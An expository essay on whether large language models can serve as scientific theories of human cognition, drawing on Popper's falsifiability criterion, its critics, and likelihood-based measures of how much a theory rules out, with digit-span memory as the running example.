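# Can large language models be scientific theories of human cognition? Prediction, explanation and the rule that a good theory forbids outcomes

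## The question, and what language models and theories of the mind are

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. Engineers built them for tasks such as translating, answering questions and writing code. Some linguists and psychologists also treat them as contributions to cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, remember, speak and decide, because on some tasks their outputs match what people say and judge more closely than earlier accounts of the mind did. Researchers disagree sharply about whether such a close match makes a language model a scientific theory.

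Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, call language models the leading current theories of how speakers learn which verbs fit which sentence patterns. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, makes the same kind of claim for language as a whole. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025), in *No*, deny that a language model is a linguistic theory. On their view, neither a language model nor a speaker of English is a theory, though researchers might write one down after studying either. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) dismisses the models as useless for linguistics. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a middle position, granting that language models do not replace linguistic theories but maintaining that linguists can still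 learn about language from them.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) attributes much of the debate to the lack of a shared idea of what counts as an explanation and what scientific models are for. The terms therefore need to be defined first.

### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, show that these units may differ from the ones a person reads, using the example of the openly released Pythia models, which split the word "Nine" into two tokens, "N" and "ine".

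The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, together called a neural network. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what each layer does to its input. The last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "She wrote down the list of", the network might give "names" a probability of 0.2, "digits" 0.03 and "although" close to zero.

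Training starts with weights set more or less at random. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, according to Ladyman and Nefdt in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about people into the network. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces the underlying idea to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1951 was trying out ways to predict the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Models now work at a much larger scale, and the design of the network lets a word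 far back in the text affect the next prediction.

To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the lengthened text.

Many models then go through a second round of training, called fine-tuning, on a smaller and more specialized body of material. Companies use people's ratings of answers to fine-tune chatbots to be helpful and polite. Psychologists can fine-tune a model on written records of experiments so that it predicts what a participant will do next. The weights then reflect both rounds of training, which makes it harder to say what the model learned from each.

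The usual score for a language model is perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. If the model gives the successive tokens of the text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of the reciprocal, 256, which is 4. This means that on average the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A second model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, which is better, and the best possible score is 1. Scores can be compared only on the same text, cut into the same tokens. The standard design gives every token a probability above zero, so a bizarre text raises the perplexity, sometimes hugely, but no text strictly contradicts the model.

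### What a theory of the mind should deliver

One of the best-known findings in psychology is that people can easily repeat back a short list of digits read to them but fail with a long one. *Short-Term Memory*, a chapter in an online textbook, has readers test themselves on rows of three to ten digits, at about one digit a second. Most people start to struggle somewhere after the six-digit row. Psychologists once put the span of most adults at between five and nine digits, with an average of about seven, the number that George Miller made famous in 1956.

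Here are some results for an experiment of this kind, invented for illustration, next to the values of a curve fitted to them.

| Digits in the list | Lists repeated correctly | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 95% |
| 6 | 72% | 73% |
| 8 | 28% | 27% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% |

The column of results records what happened, but it implies nothing about lists of seven digits or any other case it doesn't include.

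The curve's formula is 1 / (1 + e^((L − m)/s)), where L is the length of the list, m is the length at which people get half the lists right, and s sets how gradual the decline is. With m = 7 and s = 1, it passes within a percentage point of every result. It summarizes the table in two numbers and estimates recall at the lengths in between. But the same formula with s = −1 would have fitted just as closely if people had found long lists easier than short ones, so the good fit doesn't explain why recall falls as lists get longer.

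One claim about the mind is that immediate memory holds only about seven items and loses whatever does not fit. This rules out an ordinary adult hearing thirty random digits once and repeating them all without error. It also rules out the limit disappearing when the experimenter switches from digits to random letters.

This claim ran into difficulty because some trained memorisers can repeat lists many times longer than seven digits. They use knowledge they already have and schemes prepared in advance for storing and retrieving the digits, so a defender of the limit can say that the items are familiar groups, not single digits. For example, 1, 9, 4, 5 is one item to anyone who thinks of the end of the war. But the defender must then accept that a memoriser who cannot form such groups should drop back to an ordinary span.

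Another account is that the limit is one of time, with people retaining only about two seconds' worth of speech by silently repeating it. But when a list stops without warning and listeners must recall the end of it, they manage only the last three to five digits, which is less than two seconds' worth, so silent repetition cannot be the only limit. A result like this could not count against the fitted curve, because the curve has no term for whether the listener knows when the list will stop.

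### Data, model and theory

The individual answers in the digit experiment are data. The fall in recall as lists get longer is more stable, and Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, call this kind of regularity a phenomenon. Their main example is the melting point of lead. Repeated readings differ slightly because each depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer, and when the observer looked. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. It cannot explain why one particular reading came out a little high, and physicists do not consider that a flaw in the theory. In the same way, a theory of memory should account for the decline with length, but it need not explain why participant 12 swapped a 4 and a 5 on one trial, which may have been due to a distraction such as a cough in the corridor.

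A language model is trained to predict data, and its score depends on every token, including mistakes. A network may therefore beat a theory at predicting individual answers, which the theory never tried to predict. A fair comparison requires specifying whether the target is the individual answers or the phenomenon.

Here, a theory is a set of claims about how something works that imply some observations should not occur. A model is a constructed system that researchers study in place of the thing they care about, as engineers study a small ship in a tank. Findings about the model do not automatically apply to the real thing. *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a ship a hundred times longer than its model need not meet a hundred times the water resistance, and that finding the true relation requires separate study. For language models, the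 rule that connects the model's output to human behavior is called a linking hypothesis. A common one, which Shah and Varma describe, is that people take longer to read words that the model gives a lower probability. Without such a rule, the model's probabilities cannot be used to predict reading times. Shah and Varma also warn that many of these links are tenuous, which leaves it unclear whether the model explains anything about people.

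The word "model" in "language model" does little to show whether such a system is a theory. At minimum, a language model is a statistical model of a collection of text. Ladyman and Nefdt argue that it is a good one and that it also captures some of the structure of language itself, but they lean towards the view that it falls short of being a theory. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, uses a thought experiment to distinguish models from theories. Suppose that engineers built a perfect replica of someone's brain. It would judge sentences exactly as that person does, and linguists could run experiments on it. Müller holds that it would be a masterpiece of engineering but not a theory of language, because a theory consists of statements that describe and explain, and the replica contains none. This seems right about the replica taken alone, but it leaves open whether its builders had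 a theory and whether its design expresses one.

### Fitting, predicting, generating and explaining

People who say that a language model "accounts for" human behaviour may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Fitting means adjusting a model until its outputs lie close to data already in hand, as with the choice of m = 7 and s = 1 above. Predicting is harder because the model must match data that were not used to adjust it. If the experimenters had kept back their results for seven-digit lists, the curve would have predicted 50% for them, and that could have been wrong. Researchers test language models in the same way, on held-out data not used in training. With the largest models this safeguard can fail because the training text may include the test material, and Ladyman and Nefdt note that the companies' secrecy makes this hard to rule out.

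Held-out data can also be more or less similar to the training data. Predicting how the same participants respond to new lists is a mild test, predicting new participants is harder, and predicting a new task is much harder still. Popov (2023) argues that psychologists should be convinced by a theory of memory only when it gives precise predictions for individual people in any new memory task, with no refitting beyond a standard set of tests for each person. That standard is very demanding, but it shows that a good score on data much like the training data may mean little.

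Generating means producing new data that resemble real data. Even the curve can do this crudely, by marking a simulated person's answer to eight digits correct with a probability of 27%. A language model can generate the whole answer, including any wrong digits. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, distinguishes between using such outputs as stand-ins for human participants, using a language model as a model of human thinking, and studying the language model out of interest in the model itself. The same experiment can serve all three purposes, but the conclusions differ. A model that predicts well can still generate poorly. In prediction, it receives the person's real earlier answers at every step, so its own errors don't carry over. If it has to generate a whole session, it works only from its own earlier outputs, and small errors can accumulate.

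Explaining results means saying why they come out as they do and not otherwise. Onea and colleagues imagine a sealed box that always forecasts tomorrow's weather correctly and that nobody can open without destroying it. They say hardly anyone would call the box a theory of meteorology, because it adds nothing to human understanding. Shah and Varma, by contrast, hold that prediction matters more than explanation when researchers apply language models to the mind. Accurate forecasts won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what theories are for.

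Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model on many thousands of digit-list trials, and it then predicts new participants' answers better than any psychologist can. The model has fitted and predicted people's answers, and perhaps generated them. But its score alone does not favour either the view that memory holds a fixed number of items or the view that it holds a fixed number of seconds of speech. Someone would still have to find a claim about memory in the weights or the design of the network, and state it.

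### Two questions to keep apart

Whether language models are theories is a separate question from whether they are good theories. Critics too often confuse the two, and Müller, himself a critic, finds this mistake in an argument by the linguists Fox and Katzir. Fox and Katzir had argued that language models cannot count as scientific theories because the models miss basic features of human language, such as the difference between what speakers know and what they happen to say. Müller replies that several established schools of linguistics would fail the same test, and that their theories may be bad but are still theories.

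The two questions call for different evidence. Whether something is a theory depends on whether anyone can say what it implies about people and which observations would contradict it. Whether it is a good theory depends on how well those implications match the observations. Piantadosi concedes that language models learn from thousands of times more text than any child hears. This may count against them as an account of how children learn, but it doesn't affect whether they are theories. High accuracy in predicting people's judgements also bears only on quality, and it becomes relevant only once there is a claim for it to support. Ambridge and Blything need to show that language models are theories and that they are good ones. Onea and colleagues need to show only that they are not theories, though they add that language models probably work so differently from people that even studying them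 would teach linguists little about the human capacity for language.

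## Popper's criterion: a good theory forbids outcomes

The rule that some possible observation must be able to contradict a theory goes back mainly to Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science from Vienna. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) traces the idea to 1919, when he was a student. He and his friends were arguing over Einstein's theory of relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis, and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper grew dissatisfied with all of them except Einstein's. He wanted to know what makes a theory scientific, whether or not it is true. He was not objecting that the other three were false, since few in his circle would have said they believed Einstein's theory either.

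### The drowning child and the eclipse

Popper helped Adler with social work among children in Vienna, and once described to him a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case in light of the theory, and then counted it as support.

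Popper illustrated the problem by imagining one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of an unconscious drive into something admirable. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that didn't fit both theories. Admirers considered this the theories' great strength, but he came to see it as their weakness.

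A good theory can explain opposite outcomes, as long as it rules out one of them in each case. Physics explains why a stone sinks and a cork floats, and anyone who knows their densities can predict which will sink. But a follower of Adler could not have ruled out either act from anything known about the two men beforehand.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends passing light, so stars that appear close to the Sun should look slightly displaced away from it. Daylight normally hides these stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. An expedition under the British astronomer Arthur Eddington did this in 1919 and found the displacement. If the stars had stayed where they were, as almost everyone before Einstein would have expected, the result would have counted against the theory. Popper adds in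 a footnote that this is slightly too simple, because older physics could account for about half of the effect if one assumed that light behaves like a stream of projectiles. The riskiest part of the prediction was therefore the size of the displacement, and a vaguer prediction that the stars would move a little would have been much safer.

Popper concluded from this contrast that every good scientific theory is "a prohibition", and that "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." A theory forbids an event if a true report of that event would contradict the theory. In his view, a successful prediction supports a theory only if people without the theory would have expected a different outcome.

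Popper thought a theory that forbids nothing could still have value. He believed Freud and Adler had seen important things, and that someone might one day turn their ideas into a testable psychology.

### Potential falsifiers and empirical content

Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines falsifiability using basic statements, which report that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that there is a raven in a certain region. A theory is falsifiable if it divides all conceivable basic statements, including false ones, into those it contradicts and those it allows, with at least one statement in each group. The statements it contradicts are its potential falsifiers. The theory does not imply that the others are true. For example, "All planets move in ellipses"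 allows a planet to be at a given spot tonight, but does not imply that one is there.

Popper shows that a theory can have consequences for particular events without forbidding any observation. "Every occurrence has a cause" and "A catastrophe is occurring here" together imply that this catastrophe has a cause. No observation could contradict that conclusion, because anyone who looks for the cause and finds none can suppose that it is still hidden.

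Popper calls the class of a theory's potential falsifiers its empirical content. This content grows across three claims adapted from one of his examples: all planets move in closed curves, all planets move in ellipses, and all planets move in circles. Every circle is an ellipse and every ellipse is a closed curve, so each claim rules out more orbits than the one before.

| Observed path of a planet | "All move in closed curves" | "All move in ellipses" | "All move in circles" |
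|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Elongated ellipse | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Egg-shaped loop | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Open spiral | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

If F(x) stands for the potential falsifiers of a claim x, then

F(closed curves) ⊂ F(ellipses) ⊂ F(circles),

where the sign ⊂ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, which contains something more besides. Popper's definition is that one claim is more falsifiable than another when their potential falsifiers stand in this relation.

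The stronger claims are also less probable. If all planets move in circles, they also move in ellipses and in closed curves, so the claim about circles cannot be more probable than the other two. Suppose someone who knows no astronomy thinks a newly found planet is equally likely to follow any of the four paths in the table. Then "closed curve" has a probability of 3/4, "ellipse" 1/2 and "circle" 1/4. "It moves along some path" has a probability of 1 and forbids nothing. A scientist who wanted only to avoid error would therefore claim as little as possible. Popper thought that science aims instead for claims with a great deal of content, which are improbable because of their logical form.

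This preference has a limit. A self-contradictory theory forbids every observation, including whatever actually happens, so Popper also requires a theory to be consistent.

The definition also leaves many pairs of claims unranked. For example, it can't rank "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses" against "All planets move in circles", because neither claim's set of potential falsifiers contains the other's. A comet on an egg-shaped path would contradict only the first claim, and a planet on a long ellipse would contradict only the second. For such cases, Popper proposed comparing theories by their "dimension", which depends on how many simple observations it takes to contradict each one.

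### Whether a theory is falsifiable, how much it forbids, and whether it has failed

People who use Popper's terms often confuse three questions: whether any possible observation would contradict a theory, how much the theory forbids, and whether any observation has contradicted it.

The claim that all planets move in circles is false, but that does not make it unscientific, because it is falsifiable and forbids a great deal. The claim that life exists somewhere beyond the Earth is not falsifiable, because no finite search could cover everywhere. It may well be true, but it deserves no credit for never having failed.

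Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, objects that the criterion is too generous because it admits psychics who offer to help the police with murder cases. Their predictions can fail, and usually do when properly tested. This is awkward if "scientific" is a term of praise, but it's less of a problem if we separate whether a claim is falsifiable from whether it has survived testing.

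Popper considers a theory falsified only when a reproducible effect contradicts it and that effect has a testable description, so one contrary report is not enough. One claim about immediate memory is that it holds about seven items. If an untrained adult once repeated thirty random digits without error, a psychologist would reasonably suspect that someone had leaked the list. The same adult doing it every week in front of different psychologists would be strong evidence against the claim.

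Popper argues that a single true statement about the orbit of Mercury can logically contradict Kepler's laws of planetary motion, while no number of such statements could prove them. Some critics object that nobody can refute a law of nature any more conclusively than they can prove it, since the contrary observation may itself be mistaken. Popper replies that this confuses logic with practice. He agrees that every observation is open to doubt in practice, and notes that most people who dissected hearts before William Harvey saw what they expected to see.

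Popper's criterion requires scientists to agree, at least for the time being, on which observation reports to accept. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that what people observe depends partly on the theory they already hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if this effect were strong enough, supporters of rival theories might never agree on a report that refuted either theory. This limits the criterion, though probably only slightly when the observation is as plain as whether someone repeated a list correctly.

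### Content without truth, and content from padding

A theory can forbid a great deal and still be false. Even the weakest of the three claims about orbits is strictly false, because Mercury's ellipse slowly turns and the planet never quite retraces its path. Popper accepts that most bold theories will fail. He recommends them because their failures are informative, and he prefers a theory that has high content and has survived severe tests.

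A harder difficulty, which philosophers call the tacking problem, is that adding an unrelated claim to a theory increases its content. Suppose we combine the claim that all planets move in ellipses with the claim that no untrained adult can repeat thirty random digits. Anything that contradicts either claim contradicts the combination, so the combination has more potential falsifiers than the claim about planets alone. Popper's definition therefore ranks it higher, even though we have learned nothing more about planets.

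The problem gets worse when the predictions succeed. Suppose Mars appears where the ellipse predicted. If that success supports the theory as a whole, it also supports the claim about digits. Norton raises a closely related complaint about real science. Newton's mechanics passed tests for centuries, but those successes gave no support to the absolute state of rest that Newton had included in it. Absolute rest did not even add content, since physicists could drop it without changing any prediction.

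A sensible remedy is to ask what each part contributes. If removing the claim about digits changes no prediction about planets, then observations of planets are not evidence for that claim, and its support must come from experiments on memory. Norton describes something like this for James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, where a particular experimental effect supported each term. This is harder when the parts produce predictions only in combination. For example, Einstein's theory of gravitation consists of ten linked equations, and physicists mostly tested it as a whole.

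### Claims about probability

Scientists routinely test some claims that appear to forbid nothing. One example is the claim that a coin is fair, meaning that heads has a probability of 1/2 on each toss. If the coin is fair, twenty heads in a row has a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. That result would be very unlikely, but it would not contradict the claim, and neither would a thousand heads in a row. Every finite run of tosses has a probability above zero, so in strict logic the claim has no potential falsifiers.

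Popper saw that this threatened his whole account, because physics is full of successful claims about probability. He also saw that if theories could appeal to any event, however improbable, one could "explain" gravity by supposing that particles move at random. The universe would only need to have lasted long enough to include a stretch in which they happen to move as if they attracted one another. The same story would explain any other regularity equally well.

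Popper answered that scientists should adopt a rule never to explain a reproducible effect as a series of coincidences. A single run of twenty heads may be luck. But if the same coin produces another such run whenever someone tries, they should reject the claim that it is fair, even though logic does not force them to. Under this rule the claim does forbid some results, but only once scientists have decided how improbable a result must be to count as a failure.

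As with the claim about the coin, no text strictly contradicts a language model. Anyone testing one as a theory must therefore add a rule for rejecting it, preferably before seeing the data. What the theory rules out is then a matter of degree.

### Finding the part that failed

Popper's picture also seems to assume that a failed prediction refutes the theory that produced it. But a theory almost never produces a prediction alone. To say where a planet will be tonight, an astronomer needs the laws of motion, the positions and masses of the other planets, and some confidence in the telescope. If T is the theory, A the set of auxiliary assumptions and P the prediction, the reasoning runs:

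T and A together imply P. P is false. Therefore T and A are not both true.

This does not show whether to give up T or something in A, a point known as the Duhem–Quine thesis after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Popper accepted the logical point. He wrote that no conclusive disproof of a theory is possible, and listed ways a defender can always avoid refutation: adding a convenient assumption, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, or doubting the theorist who derived the prediction.

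Popper let researchers add an assumption to save a theory only if the amended theory forbids more than the original did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his favourite example. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This assumption saved the laws, but it also implied that a planet would be in a particular part of the sky, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there.

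An ad hoc rescue removes a contradiction between a theory and the evidence but predicts nothing new. Popper accused Marx's followers of this. Marx's theory had implied that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When it came elsewhere, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. In Popper's view, this saved the theory from refutation but made it unscientific.

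By this standard, it seems acceptable to defend the seven-item limit on memory by saying that trained memorisers remember more because they group items into familiar units. An experimenter can test this by checking whether they lose their advantage with material they cannot group.

It isn't always easy to tell a good rescue from a bad one. Popper's example of a bad one was the proposal by the physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move. Popper thought it served only to explain away an awkward experiment and had no testable consequences of its own. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later showed that it did. Popper admitted the mistake in a note and then claimed only that the proposal was less testable than Einstein's theory.

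Norton objects to the idea of ad hoc rescues for a different reason. He says it makes a hypothesis suspect if its author already knew the facts it was meant to explain, and acceptable if the author did not. That would be odd, because the evidence is the same either way. The objection works against some of Popper's remarks about genuine tests but not against the rule about content, since anyone can compare what a theory forbids before and after an amendment without knowing what its author had in mind.

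Scientists must also decide when to stop defending a theory against failed predictions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined astronomers before Einstein who discover a planet that does not move as Newton's laws require. They suppose that another planet is disturbing it, but fail to find one. They then suppose that a cloud of dust is responsible. Lakatos thought that even a string of such failures would not make them abandon Newton's theory, because they had no alternative. Something similar happened with Mercury, which strayed from its calculated path. Astronomers proposed that a planet called Vulcan was disturbing it, but never found Vulcan where it should have been. They kept using Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one.

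Lakatos therefore proposed judging research programmes, his term for series of theories that share a core of assumptions. When predictions fail, researchers protect the core and adjust the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed, as the prediction of Neptune was. It is degenerating if each new version only accounts for observations that had already contradicted the previous one.

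Lakatos departs only partly from Popper, who never required scientists to drop a theory at its first failure when they had no better one. But Lakatos's version suits a young field better, because it allows early theories to be wrong in many details. Its weakness is that it gives no rule for how long scientists should wait before abandoning a programme. One that has been degenerating for twenty years might still recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time.

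### Norton's objection from successful science

Norton mainly argues that successful scientists do not work as Popper recommends. In his view they reason inductively: they take evidence to strengthen or weaken the support for a theory, and sometimes to establish it beyond reasonable doubt. Popper denied that evidence could do either, and held that passing tests shows only that a theory has not yet been refuted.

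Norton looks at what scientists wrote when they had to defend their fields in public. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences published a defence of evolution. Its chapter on the evidence argues from fossils, anatomy and DNA to the theory, and mentions a prediction only once, in a passage about the Big Bang. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is nearly 2,400 pages long and mentions falsifiability once. It grades its findings by how well the evidence supports them. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

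Einstein, Popper's model scientist, does not fit the criterion very well either. In 1913 he and a friend calculated that an early version of his theory of gravitation explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from expectation (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He is not known to have complained about this, and he kept the theory for two more years.

Norton presents another example from Einstein as resistance to falsification, but it is weaker because Popper's own rule requires a reproducible effect. In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller reported an effect that contradicted special relativity. Einstein agreed that the result would be fatal to the theory if others confirmed it, and offered to bet that they would not. Later experiments did not reproduce Miller's effect.

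A defender can say that Popper was proposing how scientists ought to work rather than describing how they do. Norton answers that scientists have known of the proposal for decades, and almost all have ignored it without seeming to suffer. He also takes up an argument from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A government that acts on a climate forecast needs some reason to believe it, and "nobody has refuted this yet" is a poor one. Popper has no good answer to this. His ban on inductive support looks like a mistake, and the rule that a good theory forbids outcomes does not require it.

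The idea of prohibition itself holds up better, because Popper's potential falsifiers are possible observations, and nothing in his definition requires them to lie in the future. Norton describes archaeologists who record everything at a site before builders destroy it. He says the criterion wrongly excludes their theory about the inhabitants, because no new evidence can ever appear and so the theory makes no new predictions. But if the theory is that the inhabitants lived on fish, a site full of sheep bones with no fish bones would have counted against it. Evolution also forbids many observations, even when its defenders aren't making predictions. For example, rabbit fossils in rocks older than the first fish would be very strong evidence against it.

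Norton himself treats unfalsifiability as a warning sign. He imagines someone who proposes a new force of nature that acts only in a parallel universe beyond our reach. No observation could refute the proposal, and for the same reason none could support it. The strongest reason to keep Popper's criterion is that an observation supports a theory only if the theory gave some reason to expect that observation over others, so a theory that fits every possible outcome equally well can't be supported by any of them. This argument doesn't depend on Popper's distrust of induction.

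### A usable form of the criterion

It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who offers a theory to state its claim and the assumptions that connect it to observation, and to say beforehand which results would count against it. If the claim is about probabilities, they should also say how far, and how reliably, results must depart from it to count as a failure. Each part of the theory should get credit only for predictions that depend on it. After a failure, they may change an assumption, but the change should expose the theory to some new test. Meeting these conditions doesn't show that a theory is true, and one failure need not be a reason to abandon it if there is no better alternative.

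The two accounts of memory for digits can meet Popper's requirements. If immediate memory holds about seven items however long they take to say, people should remember as many long words as equally familiar short ones. If it holds about two seconds of speech, they should remember fewer long words. A psychologist can decide in advance how large a difference would count, run the experiment, and give up whichever account turns out wrong, or amend it in a way that someone else can test. Anyone who presented a language model fine-tuned on digit trials as a theory of memory would likewise have to name a pattern of recall that would make them withdraw the claim, and not simply retrain the model until it matched.

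## Measuring how much a theory rules out

We can't rank many pairs of theories by comparing their sets of potential falsifiers, and a claim about probability strictly has no potential falsifiers. Both problems shrink if we compare how theories divide probability among the possible results. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a theory can make some results more likely only by making others less likely.

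### Dividing a fixed total of probability

Suppose a psychologist asks people to name any digit from 0 to 9. Under Theory A, most people avoid digits that seem too obvious and say 3 or 7. Each of those two answers has a probability of 0.45, and each of the other eight has a probability of 0.0125. Under Theory B, people have no favourites, and each of the ten answers has a probability of 0.1.

If someone says 7, the answer supports A over B by 0.45 to 0.1, or 4.5 to 1. If someone says 2, it supports B over A by 0.1 to 0.0125, or 8 to 1. Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios, and for independent answers they multiply. If nine people out of ten say 3 or 7, the evidence favours A by 4.5⁹/8, or about 95,000 to 1. If only two of the ten do, as we would expect under B, it favours B by 8⁸/4.5², or about 830,000 to 1. So the evidence can count strongly against A even though A doesn't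 completely rule out any answer.

Now take model C, on which everyone says the same digit, but which leaves open what the digit is. It has a dial with ten positions, and each position gives one digit a probability of 1 and the rest 0. Someone who hears the answer 7 and then turns the dial to 7 can report a perfect fit, better than A's by more than two to one. They could have done the same after any other answer. If nothing favoured one position over another beforehand, C's prediction for any digit before tuning is the average over the positions:

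(1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × 0) = 0.1.

| Answer | Theory A | Theory B | Model C, before tuning | Model C, tuned to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 7 (each) | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Any other digit (each) | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Before tuning, then, C predicts the first answer no better than B does if all the dial's positions are equally likely. If someone expected all along that the dial would end up at 3 or 7, C does favour those digits, but it gives the other eight a lower probability, just as A does.

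Tuning is not a fault in itself, because a tuned model can still rule out outcomes. Suppose the dial has to stay where the first answer put it. C then implies that the next person will also say 7, and a single different answer refutes it. If the first three people all say 7, C's averaged probability for the run is still 0.1, against about 0.09 for A and 0.001 for B. C scores slightly higher than A because it could adjust only to the first answer, and either of the next two could have refuted it.

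*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, works through a similar case with a coin. Ten tosses produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. A coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence would do so with probability 1, and a fair coin with probability 1 in 1,024. But the coin could have been rigged for any of the 1,024 possible sequences, so anyone who started with a 1% suspicion of rigging has to divide that 1% among all of them, and still has a 1% suspicion after the tosses. If the next ten tosses repeat the sequence exactly, the odds become about ten to one that the coin is rigged.

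*Your Strength as a Rationalist* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies the criterion to everyday reasoning, arguing that "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." Yudkowsky's example is a mistake of his own. Someone in an online chatroom said that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who believed that paramedics had to take such patients to hospital. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that had alarmed him, so he concluded that the friend must be fine. In fact, the friend had made the story up. The story was improbable given what Yudkowsky believed about ambulances, but he found a way to explain it when he should have doubted it.

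That is right about people who would have expected every outcome equally. It's too harsh on people who can explain any outcome afterwards but expected one more than the others beforehand, and this difference matters for neural networks.

Perplexity already scores language models in this way. On a text of n tokens, the likelihood ratio between two models is the ratio of their perplexities raised to the power n. If two models have perplexities of 4 and 2 on a four-token text, the second assigns the text 2⁴, or 16, times the probability that the first does. A language model concentrates its probability on a tiny share of all possible texts, and it scores worse when the actual text falls outside that share. In this sense it rules out most possible texts, but deriving a claim about people from this requires a linking hypothesis.

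### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

Long before language models, psychologists had theories of memory, learning and choice that were hard to test because they contained numbers that researchers could adjust to match their data. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that a close match alone is little support for a theory. Readers also need to know how flexible the theory is, meaning which results it could not have fitted, and whether the data are too noisy to rule those results out. Finally, they need to know how likely other outcomes were, because the theory might have fitted every outcome that anyone thought plausible. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory in psychology that had been supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress.

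One of their cases is a graph with a different measurement on each axis. The theory allows a region of the graph, which may be large or small, and the data are a point with error bars, which may be long or short. The point falls inside the region in all four combinations, so the theory always fits, but the fit gives it much support only when the region is small and the error bars are short.

van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, put numbers on this case by inventing a trial with veterans who have post-traumatic stress disorder. Some receive psychotherapy alone and others receive it with a drug. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of therapy alone anywhere below 50%, and the rate with the drug anywhere above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. In the invented results, a quarter of the patients recover with therapy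 alone and three quarters with the drug, which suits both hypotheses perfectly. The table gives the likelihood ratio of each hypothesis against an open-minded alternative on which every pair of success rates is equally likely.

| Hypothesis | 4 patients per treatment | 20 patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Specific | 4.37 | 16.53 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from eight patients than the vague one gets from forty. More patients would add little support for the vague hypothesis, because it covers a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, so its ratio against the open alternative can never exceed 4 to 1. The specific hypothesis covers one hundredth of them, so its limit is 100 to 1. But if the recoveries had fallen a little outside its narrow range, its ratio would have dropped quickly towards zero.

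Counting the outcomes that a theory excludes can still mislead. Suppose someone forecasts that it will rain in Turin on exactly three days of a 30-day month, an example based on one from the psychologist Paul Meehl. The forecast allows only 4,060 of about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, so it forbids more than 99.999% of them. But if that month usually has three wet days, the forecast is fairly likely to be right.

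Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, argues that psychologists need to do more than report a measure of a model's flexibility next to its fit. A measure of flexibility shows only whether a bad fit was possible, but for a test to be strong, a bad fit must also have been plausible.

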